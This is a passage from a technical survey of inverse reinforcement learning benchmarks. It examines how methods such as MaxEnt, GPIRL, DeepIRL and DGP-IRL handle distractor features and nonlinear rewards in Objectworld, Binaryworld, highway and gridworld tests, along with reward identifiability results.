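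Choi and Kim also list the composite features from one run, which show what a successful reward can look like inside. FIRL produced 21 features in the comparison. Their method needed four:

| Weight | Condition |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Colour 1 is less than 3 away and colour 2 is less than 2 away |
| −11.53 | Colour 1 is less than 3 away and colour 2 is not less than 2 away |
| −7.29 | The same, and colour 3 is less than 9 away |
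| 0.51 | Colour 3 is not less than 9 away |

The first two conditions reproduce the true rule exactly. The other two involve colour 3, which is a distractor. A cell near colour 1 but not colour 2 gets −18.82 if colour 3 is less than 9 away and −11.02 otherwise, although the true reward is −2 in both cases. This hardly affects the resulting policy, because good cells still score highest and bad cells are still clearly penalised. The bonus of 0.51 for staying away from colour 3 is only 6 per cent of the weight for a good cell.

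A reward can therefore depend on a distractor and still have a low expected value difference (EVD), as long as the dependence is too weak to change many decisions. The same reward might cause more trouble in a world where the agent had to choose between two bad routes, one close to colour 3. The list shows only the most probable sample, while the method's EVD scores use an average over many samples, in which colour 3 may have less influence.

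### The highway tests

The 2011 experiments also included a simulated three-lane highway, where the agent can change lanes and drive up to four times as fast as the other traffic. Every other vehicle is either a car or a motorcycle, and either police or civilian. The features include the agent's speed and lane, and the distances to the nearest vehicle of each type, ahead and behind, in different lanes. The true reward favours driving as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle.

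Whether a vehicle is a car or a motorcycle doesn't matter, nor does the position of civilian vehicles. Each vehicle has two labels, car or motorcycle and police or civilian, just as each Objectworld object has two colours. If the police on one stretch of road all happen to ride motorcycles, slowing down near police looks much the same as slowing down near motorcycles.

Levine and colleagues supplied between 2 and 64 synthetic demonstrations of 32 steps each. With yes/no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the training road, but much better on new roads. They concluded that the other methods had learned a reward that was reasonable for the training road but used the wrong features. With continuous features, the linear methods struggled even on the training road. A second rule, which restricted speed in the rightmost lane instead of near police, gave similar results.

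They then repeated the police test with 2 to 16 human demonstrations, which were imperfect in their own ways. GPIRL still recovered the intended policy more accurately than the other methods and did about as well as it had with synthetic data, which suggests that its model of demonstrators' mistakes was close enough to human driving. In a map of the learned rewards at top speed, GPIRL's came closest to the true penalty around police vehicles.

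Choi and Kim's version of the highway task has 31 yes/no features: four for speed, three for lane and 24 for distances to the four kinds of vehicle. Fifteen are distractors, namely the three lane features and the 12 for distances to civilian vehicles. Choi and Kim's method beat FIRL on this task but did slightly worse than GPIRL.

Choi and Kim also applied their method to 500 real taxi trips in San Francisco. It predicted 86.3 per cent of turns correctly, against 80.3 per cent for linear MaxEnt. But nobody knows the drivers' true reward, so the result can't show whether either method relied on irrelevant features.

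### Separating distraction from nonlinearity

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tests that are hard for linear methods. They expected MaxEnt to perform about as well as GPIRL when given features whose weighted sum could express the reward. A poor score for MaxEnt on Objectworld could therefore come from the interaction between the two relevant colours rather than from the distractors.

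The interaction between red and blue is enough to cause a serious failure, even without distractors. In a weighted sum, being near red changes a cell's reward by the same amount whether or not blue is near. If the learner has correctly made that change negative, it must score "near blue only" higher than "near both". Its policy will then choose a cell beside an isolated blue object, where the true reward is 0, over an equally close cell with a true reward of +1. With a discount factor of 0.9, that choice loses up to 10 units of value. A Laplace prior can't fix this, since it only moves weights towards zero.

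The change in a method's error as the number of colours increases measures distraction better than its total error does, because the reward rule stays the same while the number of irrelevant features grows. GPIRL did well on this measure, since its error stayed low at twelve colours even in new worlds, where relying on distractors would have raised it.

The change in error is harder to interpret for a linear method. If a green object happens to stand beside an isolated blue one in the training world, a negative weight on green would cancel some of the excessive reward there and improve the fit. GPIRL doesn't need this correction. The correction will fail in a new world, and adding more colours creates more opportunities for such corrections. Some of the extra error would therefore be a side effect of the linear method's inability to represent the rule.

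Adding colours may also change the rewards, because each colour becomes rarer if the number of objects stays fixed. With 50 objects on a 32 × 32 grid, an average of 25 have outer colour 1 when the palette has two colours, but about four do when it has twelve. The proportion of cells with positive reward falls from roughly one in eight to one in 200. This changes how much reward can be lost and how often a demonstration of eight steps passes anything relevant. A method's error could therefore rise or fall even if it ignored every distractor.

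An experimenter could avoid most of these problems by running each method twice on the same worlds and demonstrations, once with all the features and once with only the distances to the two relevant colours. The difference between the two scores would measure how much the distractors worsen that method's performance. Neither Levine and colleagues nor Choi and Kim describe such a comparison. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) makes a similar comparison for nonlinearity, between linear and nonlinear versions of one method. In one robot-arm test, it also replaces a grid of features with the coordinates of the arm's tip.

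The 2010 highway results contain some evidence that selecting features matters separately from nonlinearity. MMPBoost, which can't discard irrelevant features, is an extension of a linear method called MMP. Levine and colleagues also ran a version, MMPBoost (S), that started with a single relevant feature, an indicator for the lowest speed, and could add others later. For a driver who goes fast but avoids speeding in the right lane, the results were:

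| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from expert's average features | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost (S) | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |

MMPBoost can construct nonlinear features, but this gave it no advantage over MMP. When it started from one relevant feature, its average speed rose to match the expert's, but its policy still sometimes sped in the right lane, the one thing the expert avoids. FIRL, which both constructs and selects features, came much closer to the expert's behaviour. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feature selection, because FIRL also considers every state when it fits the reward, while MMPBoost compares only the demonstrated path with the current best one.

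## Neural network learners on Objectworld and Binaryworld

GPIRL can ignore a feature by shrinking one weight to zero, but a neural network passes every feature through layers of weighted sums, so a feature stops affecting the output only if all the weights leading from it shrink to zero or their effects cancel. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) used a network to represent the reward in *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (later revised and retitled *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) and called the method DeepIRL. They chose a network partly for speed. GPIRL's computing time grows with the cube of the number of states it uses to represent the reward, while a trained network takes the same time for each prediction however much data it learned from.

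### How DeepIRL learns a reward

DeepIRL keeps the MaxEnt model of demonstrations but replaces the weighted sum of features with a network, r = f(x, θ). Here x is the list of features for a state and θ stands for the network's weights. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Feed the features of every state through the network to get a reward for each state.
2. Solve the planning problem for those rewards, which gives a MaxEnt policy.
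3. Calculate how often an agent with that policy would visit each state. Call this E[μ(s)].
4. Subtract it from the average number of visits in the demonstrations, μ_D(s).
5. Send the differences back through the network to find out how to change each weight.

The data push a weight θ in the direction

Σₛ ( μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)] ) × ∂r(s)/∂θ

Suppose the demonstrators visit a cell 0.5 times per path on average, and the current rewards predict 0.2 visits. The gap of +0.3 changes the network's weights in the direction that raises that cell's reward. But the same weights produce every other cell's reward, so the rewards of cells with similar features tend to rise too.

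If the network has no hidden layers, the reward is a weighted sum, and ∂r/∂θ for the weight on green is the distance to green. The formula then gives the gap between the demonstrated and predicted totals for that feature, which is the linear MaxEnt rule. Chance differences in a distractor's total can therefore cause errors in a network just as they do in linear MaxEnt. A network with hidden layers can also make a more local mistake. It can learn to use the distance to green only near red, which may correct a few errors there without affecting the rest of the map.

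Wulfmeier and colleagues used two hidden layers with only three nodes each. They recommend choosing the network's size by how well the learned reward predicts demonstrations held back from training. This can detect when a network has fitted the quirks of individual demonstrations. It is less useful against distractors if the held-back demonstrations come from the same world, because a colour that happens to match the reward there will also help predict them.

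### Why weight decay does not remove a distractor

The data term does not favour using fewer features. Only weight decay (L2 regularisation) pushes in that direction, by subtracting ½λθ² from the score for each weight. Its pull towards zero is λθ, which weakens as the weight shrinks. A Laplace prior's pull does not weaken, so it can hold a weight at exactly zero.

In the earlier example, the demonstrated and predicted totals for green differed by 0.2 when the green weight was zero, and the Laplace prior kept the weight at zero. Under weight decay, the weight moves until the remaining gap equals the pull toward zero, λw. If each unit of weight closes one unit of the gap, then 0.2 − w = λw, so w = 0.2/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, the green weight is about 0.13.

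When a relevant feature and a distractor have identical values throughout the training world, weight decay favours relying on both equally. If their weights have to add up to 1, the penalty is ½λ when all the weight is on one feature but only ¼λ when each has a weight of 0.5. In a new world, half of the response will then depend on the distractor. GPIRL's penalty instead favours relying on only one of the two, which may be the distractor.

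### DeepIRL on Objectworld

On Objectworld, DeepIRL and GPIRL did much better than linear MaxEnt. GPIRL learned a good reward from a few demonstrations, and DeepIRL matched it when given more demonstrations. These results held for both continuous and yes/no features.

These runs used the version with two colours and no distractors, so they show only that a small network can learn the interaction between red and blue but needs more data than GPIRL.

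Wulfmeier and colleagues tested distractors separately by fixing the number of demonstrations at 64 and adding colours. The first version of their paper plots the results, while the revised version describes them only in prose. Both methods performed well with the extra colours, but DeepIRL showed some overfitting in new worlds when the features were continuous. They suggest that the network used its spare capacity to fit noise from the distractors.

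Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because they report the overfitting for the continuous features, where the network had far fewer weights. With three nodes in the first hidden layer, each new colour adds three weights if the features are continuous and 96 if they are yes/no features on a 32 × 32 grid.

The test was also fairly easy. Levine and colleagues used half as many demonstrations, 32, when they varied the colours, and independent distractors do the most harm when data is scarce. It is unclear how DeepIRL handles many colours with few demonstrations, and with few demonstrations it trailed GPIRL even without distractors.

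### Binaryworld

The same paper introduced Binaryworld, a grid in which every cell is randomly blue or red. Each cell has nine yes/no features, which record its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are blue, and zero otherwise. Of the 512 possible patterns, 126 have four blue cells and 126 have five, so if the two colours are equally likely, about a quarter of the cells have a positive reward and about a quarter have a negative one.

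Suppose the neighbourhood of a cell looks like this, with B for blue and R for red:

    B R B
    R R B
    R B R

Four cells are blue, so the reward is +1. If any one of the red cells were blue, the reward would be −1. If two of them were, it would be 0. The effect of one more blue cell depends entirely on how many there are already:

| Blue cells before | Blue cells after | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
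| 3 | 4 | +1 |
| 4 | 5 | −2 |
| 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Any other number | One more | 0 |

A weighted sum has to give each blue cell a fixed effect. The best one slightly favours red and accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in reward.

GPIRL can represent the rule, but its kernel favours reward functions that give similar rewards to states with similar features. With a weight of 1 on each feature, the squared difference between two patterns is the number of cells in which they differ. Nine patterns differ from the one above in a single cell, which gives a kernel value of 0.61, but none of them has the same reward. Five have five blue cells and a reward of −1, and the other four have three blue cells and a reward of 0. A pattern with four blue cells in places where this one has red does have the same reward, but it differs in eight cells, which gives a kernel value of 0.02.

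Raising all the weights would stop GPIRL from confusing neighbouring patterns, but GPIRL would then have to learn each pattern's reward separately. A random 32 × 32 world contains only about 440 of the 512 patterns, and the demonstrations may miss some of those, so a new world will include unfamiliar ones. Wulfmeier and colleagues did find that GPIRL got the reward right for some of the patterns it had encountered but was inaccurate for those it hadn't, and that it needed many more demonstrations than DeepIRL to do well.

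A network can solve the problem by counting. Let n be the number of blue cells, and let S(z) be a steep S-shaped curve that is close to 0 when z is negative and close to 1 when z is positive. Then

r = S(n − 3.5) − 2S(n − 4.5) + S(n − 5.5)

gives +1 for four blue cells, −1 for five and 0 for any other number. Each S is one hidden node that gives all nine features the same weight, so three nodes are enough. Once a network has found this solution, it also gives the right reward for patterns it has never seen. DeepIRL reconstructed the rewards with high accuracy and outperformed the other methods in both the training and transfer worlds.

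Choi and Kim's method, which had matched GPIRL on Objectworld, did poorly on Binaryworld because it builds rewards from logical conditions. Wulfmeier and colleagues write that it would need 2⁹ (512) conditions, one for each pattern. It would actually need only 252, since the other patterns have a reward of zero, but that is still far more than the two Objectworld requires.

### A test with no distractors

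All nine features in Binaryworld are relevant, so the task can't test whether a method ignores distractors. It can test whether a method wrongly discards features that matter. Suppose a learner ignores one corner cell, and four of the other eight cells are blue. The true total is equally likely to be four or five, so the reward is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Even the best possible prediction from eight cells accounts for only 22 per cent of the variation in reward. A method that strongly favours using few features could therefore do well on Objectworld and fail on Binaryworld.

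However, a method can score poorly without discarding anything. GPIRL's assumption about similar states is enough to explain its difficulties, and linear MaxEnt would fail even with all nine features.

The revised DeepIRL paper includes a version with irrelevant inputs. The network receives a map of which object is in each cell, rather than ready-made features, and learns its own features with convolutional filters, which apply the same weights at every position. Two of its layers use 3 × 3 filters, which together let the reward at a cell depend on a 5 × 5 window. In Binaryworld, this window contains the nine relevant cells and sixteen irrelevant ones. This version needed more demonstrations than the original but approached its performance when given enough. The network may have needed the extra data to learn which cells to ignore, but it also had more weights to fit and had to learn the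 features themselves.

### Deep Gaussian processes

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* introduces DGP-IRL, which is meant to learn from few demonstrations, as GPIRL does, without GPIRL's trouble with Binaryworld. DGP-IRL stacks two Gaussian processes. The first maps the supplied features to hidden features, and the second predicts the reward from those. States with similar hidden features therefore get similar predicted rewards, even if their supplied features differ. The first process can place two four-blue patterns close together when they differ in eight cells, and can place a four-blue pattern far from a five-blue one that differs in only one cell.

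In Binaryworld, the rewards are thoroughly mixed when plotted against the original features but form clear clusters when plotted against the hidden features. Both GPIRL and DGP-IRL performed well in the training worlds, but DGP-IRL did much better than GPIRL in new worlds, which suggests it had learned something closer to a count than a list of familiar patterns.

The paper's example kernel uses a single weight for all the features, whereas GPIRL uses a separate weight for each. With the paper's kernel, the first layer can't drop a distractor by setting its weight to zero. The method would instead have to learn hidden features that don't change when the distractor does.

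The Objectworld experiment was a weak test of whether learners ignore distractors. The world has two primary colours, such as red and blue, and secondary colours such as purple and green. A cell scores +1 if it is within 1 step of red and 3 steps of blue, and −1 if it is within 3 steps of blue but not within 1 step of red. If purple and green are the only other colours, two of the four distances are distractors. DGP-IRL beat GPIRL in both training and transfer worlds, but the experiment varied only the number of demonstrations, so DGP-IRL's lead could come entirely from fitting the reward rule better.

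### Later uses of Objectworld

Objectworld remained popular as a test of nonlinear rewards, but the later experiments described here did not measure how accuracy changes as distractors are added. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) came closest to doing so. Its method saves time by estimating the demonstrator's action probabilities directly from the data instead of solving the planning problem in every round. With a neural network reward on a 16 × 16 grid, it needed about 40 demonstrations to match the expert, while DeepIRL needed about 20.

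Those accuracy results use two colours and four distances, two of which are distractors. For the runs of both methods with eight colours, which have fourteen distractors, the paper reports only computing time. On the larger 32 × 32 grid, DeepIRL took 9,116 seconds with two colours and 19,446 with eight. A picture of one small world with five colours shows that both methods recovered the general shape of the reward, but the paper gives no error score for it.

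Ju kept the number of colours at two while varying the number of demonstrations, their length and the share of them used in each update. Stochastic IRL, the method in that paper, learns a probability distribution over reward weights instead of a single set. It repeatedly samples some weights, adjusts each sample to fit a random subset of the demonstrations, and fits a mixture of normal distributions to the results. In one test world, the errors were:

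| Method | Reward model | EVD |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | Weighted sum | 48.9 |
| Stochastic IRL | Weighted sum | 33.7 |
| DeepIRL | Neural network | 31.1 |
| Deep stochastic IRL | Neural network | 11.3 |

Ju attributes the improvement to random sampling, which makes the search less likely to get stuck on a poor solution. A distribution over weights could also have been informative about distractors. If the data left it unclear whether an inner colour mattered, the weight on that colour should have varied widely between samples. The paper gives only an upper limit on the spread across all the weights, so we can't compare the spread for relevant and irrelevant features.

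*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel et al., 2021) adapted both Objectworld and Binaryworld to demonstrators with different goals. One demonstrator might score +5 near both relevant colours and −10 near only the first, while another prefers to stay away from both. The method infers how many goals there are and which demonstrations belong to each, using a shared network with five hidden layers of 256 nodes, compared with DeepIRL's two layers of three. A network this large has ample capacity to fit distractors, but the experiments varied the number of demonstrations and goals, not the number of colours. The method outperformed two older methods in both the original and adapted worlds, most clearly where the reward was nonlinear.

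### Objectworld in 2026

Rusu and colleagues used Objectworld in October 2026 to test rewards based on distance in feature space. Their simplest model learns an ideal set of feature values, θ, and scores a state by how far its own features x are from that ideal:

r = −½ [ (x₁ − θ₁)² + … + (xₖ − θₖ)² ]

The main version replaces this with distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space where volume grows exponentially with radius. The curvature makes the effect of one feature depend on the others, so the model can represent interactions with only one parameter per feature.

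Neither formula has a setting that ignores a feature. In the simple version, a value of 0 for green penalises distance from green, by ½ for a cell 1 step away and by 40½ for a cell 9 steps away. Any other value changes the preferred distance. The hyperbolic version has the same limitation, because its distance depends on the overall size of the feature list, including distractors. Such a model would probably perform worse as colours are added.

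The experiments did not test this. Rusu and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and the number of objects on the grid (from 8 to 50), but not the number of colours. Their illustration has two colours, and they do not state how many the main runs used. The hyperbolic models had lower errors than both linear MaxEnt and DeepIRL, especially in crowded worlds, and they also did better on new layouts. The comparison did not include GPIRL.

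*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, from July 2026, does look at the weights on irrelevant features. It uses a linear version of Objectworld with eight colours. Like the 2021 study, it tries to separate demonstrators with different goals. In the main test, one group seeks red and avoids blue, while the other does the reverse. The paper reports that the learned weights were accurate for the two relevant features and close to zero for the other fourteen.

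The paper's own error score casts doubt on this. The average distance between the true and learned weights, after scaling both to length one, is 1.355. Two lists of weights at right angles, which have nothing in common, would be 1.41 apart. Linear MaxEnt, which fitted a single reward to both groups, had a slightly smaller error of 1.194. The method sorted every demonstration into the correct group, but that doesn't require accurate weights.

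The default grid also contained no blue or yellow objects. A feature for an absent colour has the same value in every cell, so the demonstrations provide no evidence about its weight, and a weight near zero may only reflect the method's starting assumption. Without blue objects, the group that was supposed to seek blue and avoid red could only avoid red. When the researchers tried twenty other random grids, only one contained red, blue and black, which they needed for a test with a third group. They recommend controlling where objects are placed, or using a larger grid, and checking each world before relying on its results.

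## When demonstrations cannot show which feature matters

Demonstrations can't show which of two features matters if the two always have the same value, just as they contain no evidence about a colour that never appears in them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives the general rule that if two reward functions would produce the same data with the same probability, no method can tell them apart using that data alone.

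### Two features that always match

Take the earlier example of the boxes, and suppose that the learner scores a box by

R = w₁ × size + w₂ × colour

where size is 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, and colour is 1 for red and 0 for blue. In the training data size and colour are always equal, and if x is their common value,

R = w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x

The data can therefore determine the sum w₁ + w₂ but not how it divides between the two features. If a sum of 3 fits the person's choices best, weights of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 4 and −1 all fit equally well.

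The test then offers a large blue box and a small red one. The first scores w₁ and the second scores w₂, so the choice depends on w₁ − w₂, about which the data contain no information. A penalty on the weights can still affect the answer:

| w₁ | w₂ | Squared penalty | Absolute-value penalty | Probability of choosing large blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 17 | 5 | 99% |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 95% |
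| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 73% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5% |

The squared penalty, which is the weight decay used with neural networks, is lowest when the weights are equal, because

w₁² + w₂² = ½(w₁ + w₂)² + ½(w₁ − w₂)²

and only the last term can change once the sum is fixed. Equal weights give a tie between the two boxes. The absolute-value penalty is 3 for every split in which neither weight is negative, so it doesn't favour any of them. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove both results for linear regression. The same reasoning works for the MaxEnt and Bradley-Terry models, where the fit also depends only on the sum. A program that uses the absolute-value penalty has to return some answer, and which one may depend on details such as the order of the features or the starting weights.

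Without any penalty, the starting weights determine which feature ends up with the larger weight. Both features have the same totals, so each round of MaxEnt fitting changes both weights by the same amount, and w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value.

The result also depends on the units used for each feature. If the designer records red as 2 instead of 1, the reward becomes (w₁ + 2w₂)x in training. The squared penalty then gives weights of 0.6 for size and 1.2 for colour, so the large blue box scores 0.6 and the small red one scores 2.4. The absolute-value penalty puts all the weight on colour. Doubling the scale for size instead would reverse both results, and the same learner would pass the test. Zou and Hastie rescale all features to have the same spread before fitting, which restores the tie.

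The absolute-value penalty corresponds to the Laplace prior of MaxEnt/Lp, and Zou and Hastie point out that the squared penalty corresponds to a normal prior. The penalised answer is the single most probable set of weights, whereas a Bayesian method that keeps the whole distribution would show the ambiguity. With independent normal priors of equal width, even a million comparisons would leave the distribution of w₁ − w₂ unchanged. The method would still give each box an even chance, but its uncertainty would show that it needs a different question.

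For comparisons, "all the data" means the items the person compared. For demonstrations, it also includes the places the demonstrator could have visited but didn't, such as a small red box they keep walking past.

### What one demonstrator leaves open

A single demonstrator's behaviour does not fix the reward even when no two features match. Kang shows that one can add

Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

to the reward for any state and action without changing a MaxEnt demonstrator's behaviour. Here Φ, called a potential, can be any bounded function of the state, and s′ is the next state. Along a path, each −γΦ(s′) cancels against the discounted Φ of the following step. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no choice affects that. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that no other change to the reward leaves behaviour the same.

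For example, take two rooms, a discount factor of 0.9, and a true reward of 1 for each step that starts in room A. A potential of 0 in A and 10 in B gives a very different reward that leads to the same behaviour:

| Action | True reward | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 |
| Go from A to B | 1 | −8 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 1 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | 10 |

The equivalence depends on how the rooms work. If B's door can no longer be opened from the inside, an agent that maximises the second reward will walk into B and keep trying to leave forever, because every attempt still earns 10 under that reward. Its true reward is 1 instead of the 10 available from staying in A.

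Most distractor benchmarks avoid much of this problem because their rewards depend only on the state. In that case, according to Kang, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant, provided that only constant potentials produce a term that is the same for every action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the data also provide no information about rewards in situations that the demonstrator has no chance of reaching.

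Even knowing the exact reward of every state in the training world may not show which feature matters. If the world contains only large red boxes, worth 3, and small blue boxes, worth 0, then a weight of 3 on being large and 0 on being red fits the rewards exactly, and so does the reverse. Telling the two features apart requires a state that has one without the other, such as a large blue box.

### Experiments in chosen environments

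A learner can get more information by watching the same agent in other environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose a series of environments and observe the agent's optimal behaviour in each. Every observation rules out some reward functions, and the true one is among those that remain.

No number of experiments can determine the scale of the rewards or the constant added to them, or rule out a reward that is the same everywhere. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it superficial. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, because a suitable experiment can remove it.

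If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure has two stages:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Its choice shows which is better. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
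2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α by repeated halving until the two options are about equally attractive. The state's reward is then 1 − α.

One environment can test many states at once. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, the two searches and the gambling stage each take about seven rounds, or 21 environments in all. A single choice between a large blue box and a small red box would show which feature matters. But if every available box is either large and red or small and blue, changing where the actions lead can't reveal this.

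Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also tested a 10 × 10 maze in which the learner could only choose where to put walls. One random cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. An agent that always heads for the best cell may reveal little about the others. It might pass through a second cell because that cell is rewarding, or only because it lies on a shortest path. A maze with the second cell off the shortest path can show which explanation is right.

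The learner chose each new maze by estimating which one was sure to rule out the most reward functions. Amin and Singh compared this greedy method with random mazes, measuring the largest error in any cell's reward:

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Best result from one maze | More than 5 |
| Best random method, 25 mazes | 0.97 |
| Greedy method, 16 mazes | 0.97 |
| Greedy method, 25 mazes | 0.27 |

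These results are averages over 20 simulations in which the learner saw the agent's whole policy. Random mazes seemed to stop helping after a while, and Amin and Singh suggest that the learner had already learned what it could from typical mazes. The maze has no distractors like Objectworld's, because each cell has a separate reward and the learner never has to decide which property of a cell the reward depends on.

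### Several demonstrators with the same reward

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner can't choose the environments but can watch several experts who share one reward. The experts either face different transition probabilities or discount the future differently. For one expert who follows the MaxEnt model, the reward has the form

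r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The demonstrations reveal the policy π but not v, the value of each state, so with n states there are n unknowns. A second expert with the same reward gives another expression for it, with its own π, γ, T and v. Setting the two expressions equal gives a system of linear equations in 2n unknowns.

The reward is then known up to an added constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients in these equations has rank 2n − 1, which means the equations leave only that constant undetermined. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. On a 100-cell grid, two experts were enough when random moves were more common in one expert's world than in the other's. Two experts with different discount factors in the same world were also enough.

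Demonstrations from any number of experts cannot show how much weight the reward gives to a feature that changes independently of everything else, such as the wind. The agent can't affect the wind, so a bonus for windy steps would not change any of its choices. A learner could give the wind a large weight and still explain all the demonstrations perfectly.

This kind of mistake can be harmless. In a windy gridworld with 400 states, Rolland and colleagues observed four experts under different distributions of wind. They could not recover the true reward, but the reward they learned still produced an optimal policy under a new wind distribution. They also give a rank condition for such transfer, which requires that watching another expert in the new environment would reveal nothing further about the reward. A wrong weight on wind would matter if the agent gained some control over the wind.

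Assuming that the reward depends on a short list of features can make up for some of the missing data. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, productivity changes independently of the firm's actions. Two experts gave a rank of 552, well below the 799 needed. But when Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they recovered all three weights exactly. Their theorem for weighted sums requires linearly independent features, so it does not apply when size and colour match in every state.

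The list must also contain the right features. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) describes a corridor of five cells whose reward rises steadily from left to right. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. It therefore cannot distinguish going right from going left, and demonstrations of the best policy may teach it the worst one.

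Haug and colleagues measure the danger by the teaching risk, ρ. If the true weights have length one, ρ is the most that the true reward can change per unit of change that the learner can't see. If a box's true reward is its size, ρ is 0 for a learner that sees only size and 1 for one that sees only colour. A learner that gives size and colour equal weight in effect sees only their total, so its ρ is about 0.71. The true reward lost by confusing two options is at most ρ times the distance between their features. A large blue box and a small red one are 1.41 apart, so the limit is 1, which is exactly the reward lost by choosing the small box. Haug and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone can't guarantee good performance when ρ is large, and propose telling the learner about further features.

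Differences between demonstrators can also help the learner choose among its features. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) divide demonstrations into groups and penalise a learned reward if it fits some groups badly. In one gridworld, three groups took different routes to the same goal, and one group supplied most of the demonstrations. Ordinary MaxEnt learned a reward that overfitted the demonstrated paths, while the reward learned with the penalty reflected all three routes. The method requires a group label for each demonstration, and it can't separate size from colour if large boxes are red in every group.

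### What each kind of distractor tests

A test with independent distractors mainly measures sample efficiency, or how much data a method needs, since chance matches disappear with enough comparisons or fresh worlds. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, calculate how much a method can gain by assuming that most features are irrelevant. With d features and n comparisons, the best achievable squared error normally shrinks in proportion to d/n. If only k features matter and the method makes use of this, it shrinks in proportion to

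k log(d/k) / n

If two of 100 features matter, k log(d/k) is about 8, so the method might need only about a twelfth of the data, ignoring constant factors. In simulations with 100 features, an absolute-value penalty improved accuracy most when there were few comparisons.

This advantage does not carry over to perfectly correlated distractors. To get close to the best rate with an absolute-value penalty, Yao and colleagues assume, roughly, that shifting weight among a few features always changes the predictions. If size and colour always match, moving weight from one to the other changes nothing, so the assumption fails. Their error measure also covers only the pairs in the training data, so a reward for redness would score perfectly.

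When a distractor is perfectly correlated with the feature that matters, demonstrations cannot separate the two, so the test measures the learner's built-in bias or the extra information it received. The bias may come from the penalty, the starting weights or the units. The extra information could be a statement of what matters, as in the size-and-colour experiment of Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues.

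A designer can check whether a method is merely biased towards one feature by running the test twice, once with size as the relevant feature and once with colour. The training data is the same both times, because the person always picks the large red box. Suppose a method sees only those choices, and afterwards picks the large blue box over the small red one with probability p. It is right with probability p in the first run and 1 − p in the second, so its average is exactly 50 per cent whatever the value of p. A reliably higher average shows that the method had some other information. A bias towards size might still be useful in practice if people who sort boxes usually care about size, but passing only the first run doesn't show whether they do.

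Most correlations are imperfect, as in the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues. If colour matches size in 95 per cent of comparisons, 20 comparisons have a 36 per cent chance of including no mismatch, but 100 have only a 0.6 per cent chance. With 100 comparisons, the test again measures sample efficiency, although only about five of them help to separate the features. A reward for redness would be hard to detect using new comparisons from the same procedure, because it would still agree with the true reward 95 per cent of the time. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know how many training comparisons contained a mismatch and how the method performed on mismatched pairs alone.

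## Noise features and changed colours in the test suites of 2020

Two test suites published in 2020 include features that learners should ignore. In one, a task called NoisyObs adds random numbers to everything the learner observes. The other, MAGICAL, changes the colours of objects after the demonstrations. Both suites score a trained policy, so they provide only indirect evidence about learned rewards.

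### NoisyObs: fresh noise at every step

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) compares its tasks to the unit tests that programmers use to check one part of a program at a time. Each task is small and tests a single ability, so a failure should show what needs fixing. One task, NoisyObs, tests whether a learner can ignore irrelevant features.

The agent moves on a 5 × 5 grid and gets a reward of 1 for each step at the centre and 0 elsewhere. It can step in any of four directions or stay put, and an episode lasts 15 steps. In the paper's main text, the agent starts at a random corner, while in the appendix it always starts at (0, 0). Either way, the centre is four steps away, which leaves 11 steps for collecting rewards.

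Each observation contains the agent's two coordinates and 20 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The environment redraws all 20 at every step, so an agent waiting at the centre might observe (2, 2, 0.3, −1.1, …) and then (2, 2, −0.8, 0.4, …).

In Objectworld, by contrast, a cell's distance to green stays the same until someone generates a new world, so an agent with a mistaken reward can head for green objects. An agent in NoisyObs can't head for high noise values because its actions have no effect on the next draw. Suppose the learned reward is

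R̂ = R + w₁z₁ + … + w₂₀z₂₀

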